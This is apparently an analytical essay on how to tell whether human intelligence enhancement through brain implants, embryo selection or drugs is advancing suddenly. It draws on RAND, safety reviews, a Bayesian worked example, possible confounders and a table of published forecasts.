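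RAND concludes that no brain interface on the market has yet shown robust augmentation beyond normal human abilities under real-world conditions. Neuralink's fastest users control a cursor about as well as a healthy person with a mouse, which is still within the normal range. A device that raised an average person by 5 points in ordinary life would also fall short of RAND's standard, even though that would be a large verified gain. A gain on tests would therefore probably come before anything that met the standard.

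RAND also recommends that governments monitor the technology as it develops and promote reversibility. Reversible devices would also produce better evidence, because researchers could compare the same person with the device on and off and would need far fewer volunteers. The comparison fails if stimulation has permanently changed the brain, which an enhancement device might be meant to do.

In March 2026, China became the first country to approve an implantable brain interface for commercial use, according to the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026). The approval makes it more likely that thousands of people will eventually have a device that new software could improve. It will be a step towards use by healthy people only if a regulator allows the device for someone without an illness or disability.

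Weak safety evidence is likely to delay that step. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds that patient groups are small and sometimes overlap between studies, long-term follow-up is incomplete, and there is little information from removed devices. He concludes that no type of implant should count as generally safe. A shared registry that followed every patient for years would fix much of this, and regulators would probably want something like it before allowing trials in healthy people.

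### Why embryo evidence will be genetic first

Children born from embryos chosen this year won't take an informative IQ test until about 2037. But researchers can test a new polygenic score as soon as they build it, on adult siblings whose DNA and test results they already have. Herasight's 4,642 sibling pairs are enough to measure an R² of about 0.13 to within roughly 0.02. If someone used AI to build a score with an R² of 0.3, they could confirm its accuracy within days, before anyone used it to choose an embryo.

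This sign has already moved quickly. The predicted gain from choosing the best of ten embryos rose from 3.6 points with the public score of 2022 to 5.8 points with Herasight's. That is about 0.55 points a year over four years, or 18 times the old rate for drugs. The gain can't keep rising at that pace for long, since even a nearly perfect score would bring it only to 11.5 points.

The next evidence would come at birth. Laboratories read an embryo's DNA from a few cells, and a test on the newborn could show whether they had read it correctly. Harm would also appear early, in miscarriages and in infants' health, so researchers would learn more about the risks than about the benefit in the first decade.

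Repeated selection would be harder to check, because sibling studies can't test predictions for scores higher than anyone alive has. Until the children were old enough to test, researchers would have to rely on animals bred in the same way.

### An illustrative update

Bayes' rule shows how far a single result should move someone's opinion. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the chance of a sudden trajectory by the end of 2031 is 5%, which is about ten times what the history of technology suggests and so already includes a generous allowance for AI's effect. The result to watch for is a gain of at least 5 points on unpractised tests in healthy adults, lasting six months and replicated by a second team.

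On a sudden trajectory, the chance of seeing this by 2031 might be 0.6. It isn't higher because the progress could come in embryos, stay secret or add up to less than 5 points. Otherwise it might be 0.05, since an ordinary discovery could also turn out to be large. The chance of a sudden trajectory after seeing the result is

(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.39

So the result would raise 5% to about 39%. If 2031 passed without it, the chance would fall to about 2%.

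| Assumptions | Chance of a sudden path if the gain appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 39% | 2% |
| Starting chance of 1% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Starting chance of 20% | 75% | 10% |
| Gain four times as likely without a sudden path (0.2) | 14% | 3% |
| Half of the sudden gains stay secret (0.3) | 24% | 4% |

Someone who initially gives the sudden trajectory a 5% chance would still consider it less likely than not after a replicated 5-point gain, because one good discovery could be luck. A second large gain from a different technique within a year or so would be much stronger evidence, because AI would be a more plausible explanation for both than coincidence.

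### What could mislead

Practice is the most familiar trap, since sitting an identical test twice adds about 6 points, more than the gain in the worked example.

Hidden help during tests is a newer problem. Many studies now test volunteers at home, where they can easily use a chatbot. If a tenth of the treated group used one and scored 30 points higher as a result, the group would appear to gain 3 points. The effect cancels out if the control group cheats equally, but in a trial without a placebo, people who believe they have become cleverer may cheat more to prove it. If an implant connects to an AI, researchers would have to cut the connection during the test and leave any stimulation running, so that the score reflects only what the person's own brain can do.

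Selective publication makes chance results look like progress. If 40 teams each tested a useless technique, on average one would find a significant gain, and journals and reporters would be most interested in that one. AI makes this worse by producing more techniques to test. Teams can guard against this by registering their trials and publishing every result.

Company claims, such as Nucleus's 14 points, are only weak evidence of a sudden path. Suppose a company would announce a 5-point gain with a probability of 0.9 if the path were sudden and 0.5 otherwise. The announcement would then raise the probability of a sudden path from 5% to only 9%.

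A state or company with a strong enhancer might prefer to keep it secret. The Belfer Center's *Augmentation Nation* describes China and Russia as developing human augmentation through state programmes with looser ethical limits. Secrecy would reduce the public evidence of a sudden path without making one less likely. Secret use would also make gains harder to detect in ordinary trials. If 30% of the control group secretly took the same drug, a true gain of 5 points would look like 3.5, and the trial would need about 290 people per group instead of 141.

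### Public forecasts

Published forecasts about enhancement are mostly too vague to score. Several cover biology or technology in general, and their timelines begin only once a certain kind of AI exists.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | When anyone could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Shulman and Bostrom | Embryo selection has significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years | 2064 |
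| 2016–2017 | *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | Repeated selection in cells is more than ten years away | From 2027 |
| October 2024 | Amodei | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI | 5 to 10 years after such AI exists |
| 2025 | MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not | Ten years after AI matches human researchers |

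Neuralink wants to make an implant for everyone and has a timeline that runs to 2030. Virginia Mahieu, who directs neurotechnology work at the Centre for Future Generations, calls the plan ambitious in ICT&health's *Neurotechnologie*. She says implants are medically unjustifiable for most people, and that some experts want a moratorium on consumer implants until the risks are clearer. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review for 2026, as reported by The Sociable, says that most advances in neuroscience are incremental and that scientists understand the brain's circuits in only a few areas. The review gives no dates, so its view would be hard to disprove.

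No public forecast appears to give a size, a date and a probability for a verified gain in healthy people. A forecasting site could base a question on the worked example, asking whether two independent teams will have shown a gain of at least 5 points in healthy adults by the end of 2031. The gain would have to be measured six months after treatment began, on unpractised tests taken without outside help. The example's illustrative numbers imply a probability of about 8%.
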